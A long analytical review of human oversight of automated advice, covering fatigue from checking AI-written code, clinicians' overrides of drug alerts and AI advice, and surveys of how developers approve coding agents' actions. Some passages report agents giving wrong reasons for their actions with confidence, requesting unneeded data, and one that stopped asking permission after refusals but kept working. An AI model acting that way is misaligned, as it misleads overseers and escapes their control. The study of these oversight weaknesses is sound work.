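Checking AI-written code can be tiring even when the code is good. Verification load is the effort of checking, and verification fatigue is the tiredness that builds up from it. Unlike approval fatigue, it can affect someone who takes every check seriously. A developer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said that AI had made them work harder because "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it". *What Needs Attention?* (2025) reports a similar burden among developers and attributes it partly to tools that give them little help with checking. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) separates the work of assuring quality from the mental effort of processing the AI's output, such as choosing between several plausible suggestions.

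Surveys suggest that reviewing code is a growing part of programmers' work. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and found that their focus had shifted from creating code to verifying it. Of those who answered, 82% said they spent less time writing code.

Fan and colleagues tried to measure the effect in an experiment presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction. According to *When Help Hurts*, the CHI 2026 map's online review of the paper, 60 participants did three Python tasks. The researchers compared work without AI to three ways of using the same model: suggestions in the code, a chat, and a structured form of prompting. With AI, participants finished faster, wrote more correct code and had a lower workload. But their stress and fatigue increased from task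 to task, and an index of verification load statistically accounted for part of the increase.

The index combines failures, the time before the code first compiled, the amount of rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. These measures may reflect difficulty as much as checking. A programmer who barely checks the AI's code may have more failures and do more rewriting than a careful one, and a pause could be close reading or a rest. The participants were writing programs, not reviewing pull requests, and nearly all the measurements came from a single session. The experiment makes it plausible that checking tires people, but it doesn't show that tired reviewers miss more faults.

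Using AI to explain code may take more effort than reviewers realise. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) compared people's workload when they tried to understand code with and without AI help. The help increased their workload, whatever their level of experience. The paper attributes this to people having to understand the code while comparing it with what the AI had told them, and argues that questionnaires can't detect the increase because people are unaware of some of the effort. The extra load was about the same for short and long pieces of code, so reviewers may underestimate the effort even for a small change.

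## Clinicians observed with computer alerts and AI advice

Doctors have been responding to computer warnings about their prescriptions for decades. Researchers have counted the responses, asked experts whether they were right, and observed doctors in person as they responded.

### What an override rate measures

In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and three colleagues reviewed 17 papers on drug-safety alerts, and van der Sijs (2009) later included the review in a thesis. In most of the studies that gave figures, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Doctors at one hospital overrode only 27% of serious overdose warnings. At another hospital, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about 50% to about 75% in five years.

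Later studies still find high override rates. According to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three English cardiology wards override 69% of 199 alerts.

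Many alerts are irrelevant, so these figures are less alarming than they sound. In two of the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, more than a third of the alerts were false positives. An alert can also be correct without being a good reason to change the prescription. The patient may have already tolerated the two drugs together, or the doctor may already plan blood tests to catch any problem. In one study, expert reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the doctors' decisions to override a valid alert.

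A careful doctor and a careless one can have the same override rate. Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts, and only 10 of them give a good reason to change the order. If she responds to every alert correctly, her override rate is 90%. A colleague who accepts one alert in ten at random also has an override rate of 90%, but on average he overrides nine of the ten alerts that matter.

To tell such doctors apart, researchers have to judge individual overrides, and they find that some are inappropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often at practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. About 68% were appropriate, though more typical clinicians may have done better. The share also varied by type of alert in a study of nearly 340,000 overrides by hospital staff, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on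 patient safety. Nearly all the overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about kidney function or age were not.

Some systems make doctors give a reason for each override, but the reasons are often uninformative. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* covers US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, which required a reason for the most critical alerts. Even so, 53% of the responses were "no reason provided". Only 20% of the reasons for critical alerts were clinically useful to the pharmacists who verified the orders.

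### More alerts, lower acceptance

A steady stream of irrelevant alerts may lead people to ignore relevant ones too. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians get so many alerts that they can't spare the effort to pick out those that matter. The other is habituation, or "desensitization" in the paper's terms. The researchers analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts, so the clearest results concern reminders.

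Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year.

If the first figure reflects cause and effect, adding a reminder can reduce the total number a clinician accepts. Suppose she sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, her acceptance rate would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit. The typical clinician in the study was already getting about three per visit.

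But the figure comes from comparing different clinicians, and those who got more reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what overload would be expected to cause. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between clinicians explains this result. If so, unmeasured differences could have distorted the other estimates too.

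They found no sign of habituation. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one was accepted most often early on and then less often. It was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. However, the clinics had used the same record system since 2003, so many clinicians may have become used to reminders in general before these six appeared.

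The number of patients and visits a clinician had per year didn't predict acceptance either. This is only weak evidence that being busy makes no difference, because a yearly total doesn't measure how rushed a clinician was at any given time, and one with twice as many visits may have worked twice as many days.

Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year. This could be a reflex, but a doctor who had thought carefully about the patient the first time would also override the repeats if nothing had changed.

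Clinicians' own reports may be an unreliable measure of alert fatigue, because those who have given up on alerts may report less fatigue than those who still try to read them. One hospital clinician, interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, said the current alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved".

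### In the clinic with prescribers

Russ, Zillich and colleagues (2012), in *Prescribers' interactions with medication alerts at the point of prescribing*, observed and interviewed 30 doctors, nurse practitioners and pharmacists at a VA medical centre, for about half a day each, to see what they did between seeing an alert and responding to it. The prescribers saw 146 patients and received 320 alerts. Russ's slides about the study, *9 Factors that Influence Prescribers’ Response to Alerts at the Point-of-Care*, describe several episodes that a count of overrides would have misrepresented.

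In one observed case, a nurse practitioner prescribed niacin and pravastatin, two drugs that can interact. An alert appeared when she ordered the niacin and again when she signed the order. It appeared twice more when she ordered and signed for the pravastatin. The observer noted that the same alert had appeared four times in ten minutes or less. A log could have recorded four overrides, although she had only one decision to make.

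In another episode, a doctor overrode a warning that a new drug duplicated one the patient was already taking. He agreed with the warning, but another VA hospital had prescribed the older drug and he couldn't cancel it in the system. All he could do was tell the patient to stop taking it. He was acting on the warning, although the override makes it look as if he ignored it.

At least 21 of the 30 prescribers were confused at some point about why an alert had appeared. One doctor read out a message about a duplicate cough medicine and said, "I don't even know what that means." Some doctors turned to a pharmacist in the same room, and one pharmacist said that without her there "the doctors don't know what to do with the alert". In a log, these decisions would appear to be the doctor's alone. If the pharmacist moved to another office, the same doctors using the same software might handle alerts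 worse.

Other alerts warned against ordinary treatment. HIV patients normally take several antiretroviral drugs together, and the system flagged them as duplicates. Prescribers did find alerts helpful for new patients and for drugs they rarely used. One physician recalled missing a dangerous interaction that the computer detected.

Twenty-one of the 30 people were confused at least once, which doesn't mean that 70% of alerts were confusing. The observer's presence may also have encouraged prescribers to voice confusion they would normally have clicked past. Russ and colleagues studied what shapes a prescriber's response, and their 320 alerts do not give a rate of correct overrides.

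### Who sees the alert on a ward round

In *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds*, Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues (2011) shadowed 14 teams of doctors, 46 doctors in all, on hospital ward rounds and interviewed 16 of the prescribers. Senior doctors made most of the prescribing decisions but rarely touched the computer. Junior doctors entered most of the orders, nearly always ignored the computer's alerts, and never mentioned them to anyone else on the round.

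*JAMIA*, HealthExec's trade report on the study, adds that senior doctors occasionally called out orders from the bedside to juniors at computers in the hallway. The teams entered 96 orders on the rounds, and 48% of the medications triggered at least one alert. Prescribers read only 17% of the alerts, although an observer can't see reading and must have inferred it from what the doctors did.

In a log, these overrides would have appeared as the juniors' own, and a hospital that relied on it might have sent them on a course about drug interactions. But a junior who reads an alert still has to interrupt a senior colleague and question a decision they have just made, and better wording in the alert wouldn't change that. Baysari and colleagues expected juniors to read more alerts when they prescribed alone, but couldn't check because they only watched ward rounds at one hospital.

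Observers can also record what the software doesn't. At a Dutch teaching hospital, the prescribing system logged the alerts that doctors overrode but not those that led them to cancel the order, so it could not show what share of alerts they overrode. Van der Sijs and colleagues had a pharmacy student observe six junior doctors for three weeks each, and found that the doctors overrode 91% of alerts. They assumed the student had a negligible effect, because people generally go back to their normal behavior after one to three hours of observation. That assumption is more plausible for a three-week stay than for the short visits and sessions in most studies of AI agents.

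### The right click for the wrong reason

Van der Sijs and colleagues used a simulated task to test whether 18 junior doctors handled alerts correctly. The doctors entered 36 orders for invented patients, which set off 13 alerts. Seven were safe to override and six required a change to the order. In the invitation, the researchers described the task as a test of how user-friendly the system was. They added noise, time pressure and sometimes a pager, then interviewed each doctor about the alerts.

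The doctors handled 30% of alerts incorrectly, sometimes by taking the wrong action but often by taking the right action for the wrong reason. For example, some overrode an alert because they planned to monitor the patient, which can be a good reason, but they would have monitored the wrong thing. An observer watching only the screen would have counted these as correct overrides. When two alerts appeared on one screen, several doctors overrode the second without being aware of it.

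People can invent reasons for their actions afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson showed with the nylon stockings, so some of the bad reasons the doctors gave may not be what they were thinking when they clicked. Still, planning to run the wrong blood test is a mistake that matters for the patient, whatever led the doctor to it.

### Radiologists who compare their view with an AI's

An alert usually applies a rule that the doctor could look up, but image-reading AI may give a result without a reason. Specialists can respond to such results quite differently, as a field study from 2019 shows. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months and more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists in three departments of a US teaching hospital, and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. The radiologists often explained their thinking to students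 and trainees, so the researchers heard a good deal of reasoning without asking anyone to think aloud. But explaining a diagnosis to a student may well make a doctor more thorough, much as justifying each move helped people with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion first and then clicked to see the AI's result. A usage log would have recorded all of them as using the tool, but only those looking for lung cancer regularly took its results into account. Those assessing breast cancer or children's bone age mostly ignored the results or accepted them without much thought.

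The lung tool drew circles around possible nodules, which are small spots that can be cancerous. In most of the cases the researchers watched, its results differed from the radiologist's first opinion. The radiologist would then zoom in on the circled area, scroll through the neighbouring images, adjust the contrast and compare older scans. One radiologist, whom the paper calls Dr. T, investigated three circled areas that he hadn't flagged himself. He rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

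The radiologists formed their own view first, as Tufano and colleagues suggest for code reviewers, but in two of the three departments this wasn't enough to make them engage with the AI's result. The lung radiologists also had detailed CT scans that let them examine a circled area from many angles, and they thought the extra time was worth it. A reviewer with only an X-ray and a number from the software has less to investigate.

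The fieldwork describes how radiologists used the results but doesn't show whether their final diagnoses were more accurate. A radiologist can examine a circle at length and still reach the wrong conclusion. Newer AI systems can also give reasons for their results, which gives the user more to check, but these reasons can be persuasive even when they are wrong.

### Traffic-light warnings in Nairobi

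In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied a language-model assistant called AI Consult in 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Employees of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, and OpenAI funded it. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide most primary care in Kenya.

When a clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, and moves to the next, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change anything in response.

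Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic from the end of January to mid-April 2025. For the rest, it ran silently and recorded the warnings they would have seen. Most override studies lack this comparison, which shows how often clinicians resolve a problem without being warned.

The main measure of how clinicians responded was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the assistant's last response on at least one part of the visit was red. At first this share was between 35% and 40% both for clinicians who saw the red warnings and for those who did not.

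Penda couldn't tell from the data whether clinicians had missed the warnings, hadn't read them or disagreed with them. So its staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic, and found that the system had become so slow that advice often came too late. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also learned that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

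Late alerts are a known problem. According to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, an earlier study found that some doctors had already explained how to take a medicine and printed a leaflet about it before the alert appeared. Changing the prescription at that point means the doctor has to contradict what they just told the patient.

In March, Penda began coaching its clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic gave advice, and managers told clinicians their left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the assistant and stayed at 40% among those without it.

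Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the assistant, then reviewed a sample of visits. From March onwards, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower, which is compatible with no effect.

Korom and colleagues take this improvement as evidence that coaching works. Coaching may well have helped, but the faster software arrived at around the same time, and nobody tested them separately. The difference between the two periods could also be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals for treatment errors gives a p-value of about 0.07.

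Leaving a warning in red was also not always a mistake. The table gives the share of visits in which physicians found an error, according to the last colour the assistant gave (or would have given) for that part of the visit:

| Last colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

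Red was a useful warning of errors in diagnosis and treatment, but reviewers found no diagnostic error in more than half the visits where the diagnosis stayed red, and they found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the treatment was green. The colour did not help predict errors in the choice of tests. The reviewers also often disagreed with each other (kappas between 0.22 and 0.29), so some of these errors are debatable.

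The ideal left-in-red rate is therefore above zero. By the end of the study, the 10% of clinicians with the fewest unresolved warnings had a rate of 0%. They may have corrected every real problem and found ways to satisfy the assistant when it was wrong. Or they may have been following it automatically, especially since their managers were tracking their rates. The clinicians with the most unresolved warnings left even more unresolved towards the end, so coaching apparently didn't reach the people who needed it most.

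A clinician can also clear a warning by writing a fuller note without changing the patient's treatment. Notes became longer in the group with the assistant, and the reviewers could judge only what was in the record. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the assistant said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not significant, and the study was too small to detect one of that size, so the patients' reports don't show whether the assistant improved care or only the notes.

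In one case from the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the assistant had issued several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Penda couldn't establish from the record of alerts whether the clinician had seen them, because the software wasn't yet recording acknowledgements and red alerts weren't appearing reliably.

In Nairobi the clinicians wrote the notes and the AI checked them, but when software drafts the note from a recording of the consultation, the clinician has to do the checking. Suppose the draft includes "no chest pain", but the doctor never asked about it. No pop-up marks the sentence, and she can compare it only with her memory of the visit. A researcher would need the recording to know which lines were wrong, and would have to watch her read the draft to learn whether she looked at them.

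### Ranking alerts by severity

AI Consult uses tiered alerts, which interrupt people only for serious problems. Van der Sijs cites an earlier test by Shah and colleagues, who showed most drug alerts without interrupting the doctor. Doctors overrode 33% of the alerts that interrupted them, far below the usual rates.

Part of this drop comes from removing alerts that doctors usually override. Suppose a doctor gets 100 interrupting alerts, of which 10 are serious. She changes her order for 7 of the serious ones and 2 of the others, so her override rate is 91%. If the software now interrupts her only for the 10 serious alerts, and she still changes 7 orders, her override rate drops to 30%. No patient is safer, though she is spared 90 interruptions. Fewer interruptions might also make her read the remaining alerts more carefully, as the overload explanation predicts, but researchers could show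 that only by counting the dangerous orders she corrects.

The Nairobi study did count errors, and its results are the better evidence that a tiered system can help. But it compared tiers, AI advice and coaching combined with no assistant at all, so it can't show how much the tiers contributed. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a narrative review, found only single-site studies showing that tiered alerts are feasible.

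Severity labels may help little if the ranking is poor. In one study that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode 89% of the most serious interaction alerts, 96% of those at the middle level and 85% of the least serious. Penda spent considerable effort on its thresholds, because in early tests red warnings appeared whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. These warnings were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to document far more than they normally did, so Penda relaxed the rule. It also added the green tick, because without it clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

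The top tier can also be too strict. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies, almost all of which found better prescribing with alerts. But in one study, an alert that made it very hard to prescribe two interacting drugs together delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

### From clinics to AI agents

The clinical studies give good reasons to be cautious about simple click counts, including the high approval rates in AI agents' usage logs. A programmer answering an approval prompt, like the junior doctor on a ward round, may be carrying out someone else's decision. She may also understand a warning but have no practical way to act on it. Software companies could copy Penda's silent comparison group by running an automatic checker on every user's agents but showing its warnings to only half the users. They could then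 see how many problems people fix without a warning.

The finding that doctors are usually right to override alerts doesn't carry over easily to programmers who oversee AI agents. A doctor who overrides an alert is keeping an order that she or a senior colleague had a reason to give, whereas a programmer who approves an agent's command is accepting something the agent proposed, and may have no reason of her own to believe it is right. Clicking through prompts may therefore be much less safe for the programmer, even if she does it as often as the doctor.

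Doctors also have more training in the decisions they are checking. The radiologists had at least six years of specialist education after medical school, while anyone can ask an agent to write a program in a language they can't read. Despite their training, most of the prescribers Russ and colleagues watched were confused by at least one alert. But they could ask the pharmacist, while someone working alone with an agent may have only the agent to ask.

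Personal responsibility is another difference between clinicians and programmers. One radiologist said she still looked closely at scans when she had AI help because "at the end of the day, you're still responsible." A programmer can often undo a mistake or rely on someone else to catch it, so she has less reason to check each action. The habit of checking less becomes dangerous when she applies it to an action she can't undo.

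Finally, clinicians usually consider one patient at a time and can often examine that patient or ask another question, while a programmer may have several agents running and know little about what each has done since she last looked. A single command can also affect every customer, so one wrong choice by a programmer could harm far more people than one by a doctor, even if programmers made wrong choices less often.

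## What people say about approving agent actions

Park and colleagues had developers draw how they supervise an agent, and none of their seven stages was answering approval prompts. Other researchers have asked people about approval directly, in interviews and surveys. These can cover months of work and far more people than an observer could watch in person, but people report only what they remember and are willing to admit.

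### Control before, during and after the work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, partly because developers elsewhere hesitated to discuss confidential work. The researchers identified four forms of oversight:

- A priori control means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another relied on the default settings, and a third had little say because a different team had set up the agent.
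- Co-planning means agreeing with the agent on what it will do. Developers drafted plans with it, split the work into small pieces, and sometimes wrote the most important lines of code themselves.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stopping or redirecting it.
- Post hoc review means checking and correcting the finished work. One developer approved "every single line" of serious software, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

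Counting clicks on approval prompts would miss the limits and the plans, which may prevent more harm than the clicks do. The interviewer asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work, so the four forms partly reflect her questions. But participants separated planning from monitoring on their own.

Participants rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never chose to look at an agent's stated reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because they delegated small tasks. In production software, an agent typically ran for "a few dozen seconds to a minute", so a developer could wait and check the result. Correcting a running agent didn't always work. One developer found that the agent never got back on track, so he would stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

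A year later, 69.2% of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. People may have been monitoring more by then, perhaps because agents were doing longer tasks, but anyone who had ever had to stop an agent could truthfully give this answer. In the same survey, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, so some people must have chosen both answers.

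### Four shortcuts in review

Participants talked most about reviewing finished work, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts they used to get through it.

Some participants checked the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that he didn't care what the agent did in between. This fails when the agent departs from the plan. Another participant described agents that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere, which the plan might not show.

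Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which assumes that the tests cover everything that matters. One developer thought people could stop looking at the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. But a test of the login lockout might confirm that the fifth wrong password locks the account without checking that a successful login resets the count.

Developers also skimmed function names, summaries and the agent's explanations because they assumed a serious problem would look wrong at a glance. One compared the agent's changes with its stated reasoning and concluded it "did the right thing based on what it said". This comparison can catch an agent that contradicts itself, but not one that has consistently misunderstood the request. Another participant estimated that 10% of the time, agents were wrong about why they had done something, and said they sounded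 confident anyway.

Finally, some trusted the agent with unfamiliar work, assuming it knew more than they did. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said, though he admitted he was no judge of Go. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence against a random slip, but both agents can easily make the same mistake if the prompt leaves out a requirement.

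The researchers at first disagreed about whether these practices were risky shortcuts or ways of coping. They eventually concluded that the practices were necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can examine, and "not lazy shortcuts". The interviews are good evidence that developers felt this pressure, but they can't show that the practices work well enough, because nobody checked the code that participants had accepted. Most participants also worked at well-funded firms where the cost of running agents hardly mattered, unlike the developers in Bangladesh whom Latif and colleagues studied.

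### What people do with a prompt

Salerno and colleagues asked specifically about permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the permission questions. Respondents could choose more than one description of what they do:

| Response to permission requests | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
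| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Separately, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

Only 48% said they read requests carefully, even though that is an easy claim to make in a survey. Yet 70.1% said in the same survey that they paid close attention to permissions, so at least 24 people claimed close attention without claiming careful reading. They may have meant that they always check which file the agent wants to change, and often that is enough. Still, someone could describe the same group as 70% or 48% attentive, depending on which question they quoted. Usage logs can't resolve this, because the 93% approval rate for Claude Code that Salerno and colleagues cite doesn't show who read what they approved.

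One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". This could be habituation, or the interviewee may have correctly learned that those requests were harmless. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. A tool that learns from past approvals could create a permanent rule from a week when the user was tired.

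Respondents said they were more careful when a request looked dangerous or surprising. For 76.6%, this meant requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% checked unexpected requests more closely. Many also named things they would never allow:

- access to sensitive data (61.7%)
- access to email or other personal information (58.9%)
- administrator-level control of the machine (56.1%)
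- deletion (23.4%)

Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access, but an agent can read a file of passwords without changing anything on the machine. Someone who approves requests to read files without checking them could therefore give an agent data they say they would never share.

One interviewee rejected several requests from the coding agent Codex while debugging. It eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A person who refuses a command may mean "don't do it that way" or "don't do it at all", and a "No" button doesn't distinguish between them.

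### Care with code and care with actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They asked separately about reviewing code and approving actions because an agent can read a password or send data to another company without changing any of the code it was asked to write.

Of the developers, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Among these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a large one. The results are compatible with careful reviewers having anywhere from 59% lower to 42% higher odds of approving this way than the others.

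About 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. One type was enough to be counted, so this figure is higher than the share for any individual type, which ran from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. If developers' habits for each type were unrelated, the combined figure would be 81% even if the rate for every type were only 21%. The lower actual figure suggests that the same people approve several types of action lightly, while about a third don't often do so for any type.

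Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve an action.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers who knew of one may have more prompts to answer, or they may rely on watching the agent and interrupting it. A one-time survey can't distinguish these explanations or show whether learning about an incident changes anyone's behavior.

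### When light review makes sense

Wu, Wermke and colleagues acknowledge that approving without close review isn't necessarily a mistake. In interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One participant would not directly use AI output for a high-value task but accepted it more readily when the stakes were low.

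Suppose an agent sends a programmer 200 approval prompts in a week. Reading each one for 20 seconds takes 67 minutes. This is worthwhile only if the harm she can expect to prevent is worth more than her time:

chance of harm × chance of catching it × loss > cost of reading

If one prompt in 500 would cause harm, 200 prompts contain 0.4 harmful ones on average. If reading catches half of them, she prevents 0.2 incidents a week. Reading everything therefore saves time only if an incident would take more than 67 / 0.2 = 335 minutes, or about five and a half hours, to fix. Undoing a bad edit is usually much quicker, but recovering from the loss of a customer database could take far longer.

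The strongest case is for reading a few prompts closely and the rest hardly at all. If 180 of her prompts are for familiar tests and searches, and the other 20 include all the harmful ones, she can read just those 20 in under seven minutes and prevent as much harm. This now saves time on average if an incident would waste more than about 33 minutes.

Herley made the classic version of this argument about computer security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up the damage, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Even advice that prevents every attack is then worth following only if it takes each user less than a second a day. Herley argued that people who ignored complicated rules about passwords and web addresses were acting rationally. He also found no evidence that any of the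 certificate warnings people saw, which say that a browser can't confirm a website's identity, were about real attacks.

There is more reason to check some of an agent's actions than to check websites, because an agent builds on its earlier work and an unreviewed mistake can spoil later steps that also go unreviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a simple model. In one example, the expected harm from an unreviewed action starts at a third of the cost of reviewing it. The cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions, whereas it would be to review none if errors didn't spread. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how quickly agents' errors spread.

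The calculation also depends on whose losses are counted. Herley noted that banks usually reimbursed victims of online fraud, which gave users even less reason to take precautions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Suppose a bad command would waste two hours of the programmer's time and 200 hours of her company's customers' time. If she counts only her own time, she is right not to read all 200 prompts, but the customers would want her to read them.

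People's habits also may not follow the stakes closely. Among Wu, Wermke and colleagues' respondents, the 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the others did for six of the seven types of action. When developers rated how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning and testing, consistent differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. This suggests that personal habit matters more than the kind of work, but it doesn't show that developers ignore the stakes, because the remaining 70% of the variation could include developers adjusting to the stakes of particular jobs.

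### What the prompts leave out

This calculation requires the programmer to estimate the chance of harm and the possible loss, but the prompt may not include information about either. Wang and colleagues found that some products show only the question "Allow this action?", while others show the command and an explanation of why it might be risky.

It can also be hard to tell from a command what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, attributes 31 partly to uninformative prompts. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks like routine installation but runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. The programmer would learn hardly more from reading that line for 20 seconds than from glancing at it, and she would have to open the file to find out what the command will do.

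This weakens the case for light review, because she can't pick out the 20 prompts worth reading if the dangerous ones look like the rest. It also weakens the case for reading every prompt, because careful reading catches little when the prompt doesn't show what makes a command dangerous. For such commands, limiting the damage in advance would make more sense, for example by running the agent in a disposable copy of the project. Another option would be to show her which files the command will change.

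People don't get the missing numbers from experience either. A run of 200 harmless prompts is statistically compatible with a true rate of harm as high as 1.5%, though most people would feel by then that the agent was safe. At that rate, reading every prompt would save time overall if an incident wasted more than about 45 minutes, compared with five and a half hours at a rate of one in 500.

Even people who are trying to judge risk disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not and agreed only moderately (a multi-rater kappa of 0.52). Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because the same deletion is riskier for someone without a backup. The disagreement means that no designer can write a list of risky actions that will suit everyone.

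People are also easily misled about what an agent needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to decide what data an imaginary personal assistant could share in situations such as booking a trip. In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant requested some data it did not need. Participants shared this unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it was not. Nobody made the right decision about every item, although the researchers had asked about privacy concerns beforehand and warned participants that the assistant might ask for too much. People might be stricter with their own data, or less strict when they are busy and nobody has warned them. Much of the oversharing began with a wrong belief about what the task required, which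 reading the same prompt more carefully might not have corrected.

### How far to trust the answers

All these answers depend on memory, and people have trouble recalling prompts they dismissed quickly, even when they watch a replay of the session. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked about the past month or the most recent typical working month, so respondents probably answered from a general idea of how careful they are.

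People are more likely to remember a lapse that had visible consequences. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that an AI citing an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it." If the article had existed but said something different, the interviewee might not have noticed the lapse. Another admitted that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Some people do realize it, however. One described accepting unchecked output on low-priority work as a problem of discipline rather than awareness.

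A diary can reduce the problem if people write in it soon after the event. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) used diaries by two engineers who had built a customer-support chatbot at a software company, along with interviews with eight AI experts. The chatbot's first version drew its answers from manuals, and they often differed from how support staff actually solved problems. The engineers rebuilt it around procedures written by people, and support staff got a web page where they could correct its knowledge and record questions it had failed to answer. Oversight in this project was therefore recurring work shared by several people. Careful human evaluation took so long that the team used it selectively, particularly when automatic scores conflicted with staff's assessment.

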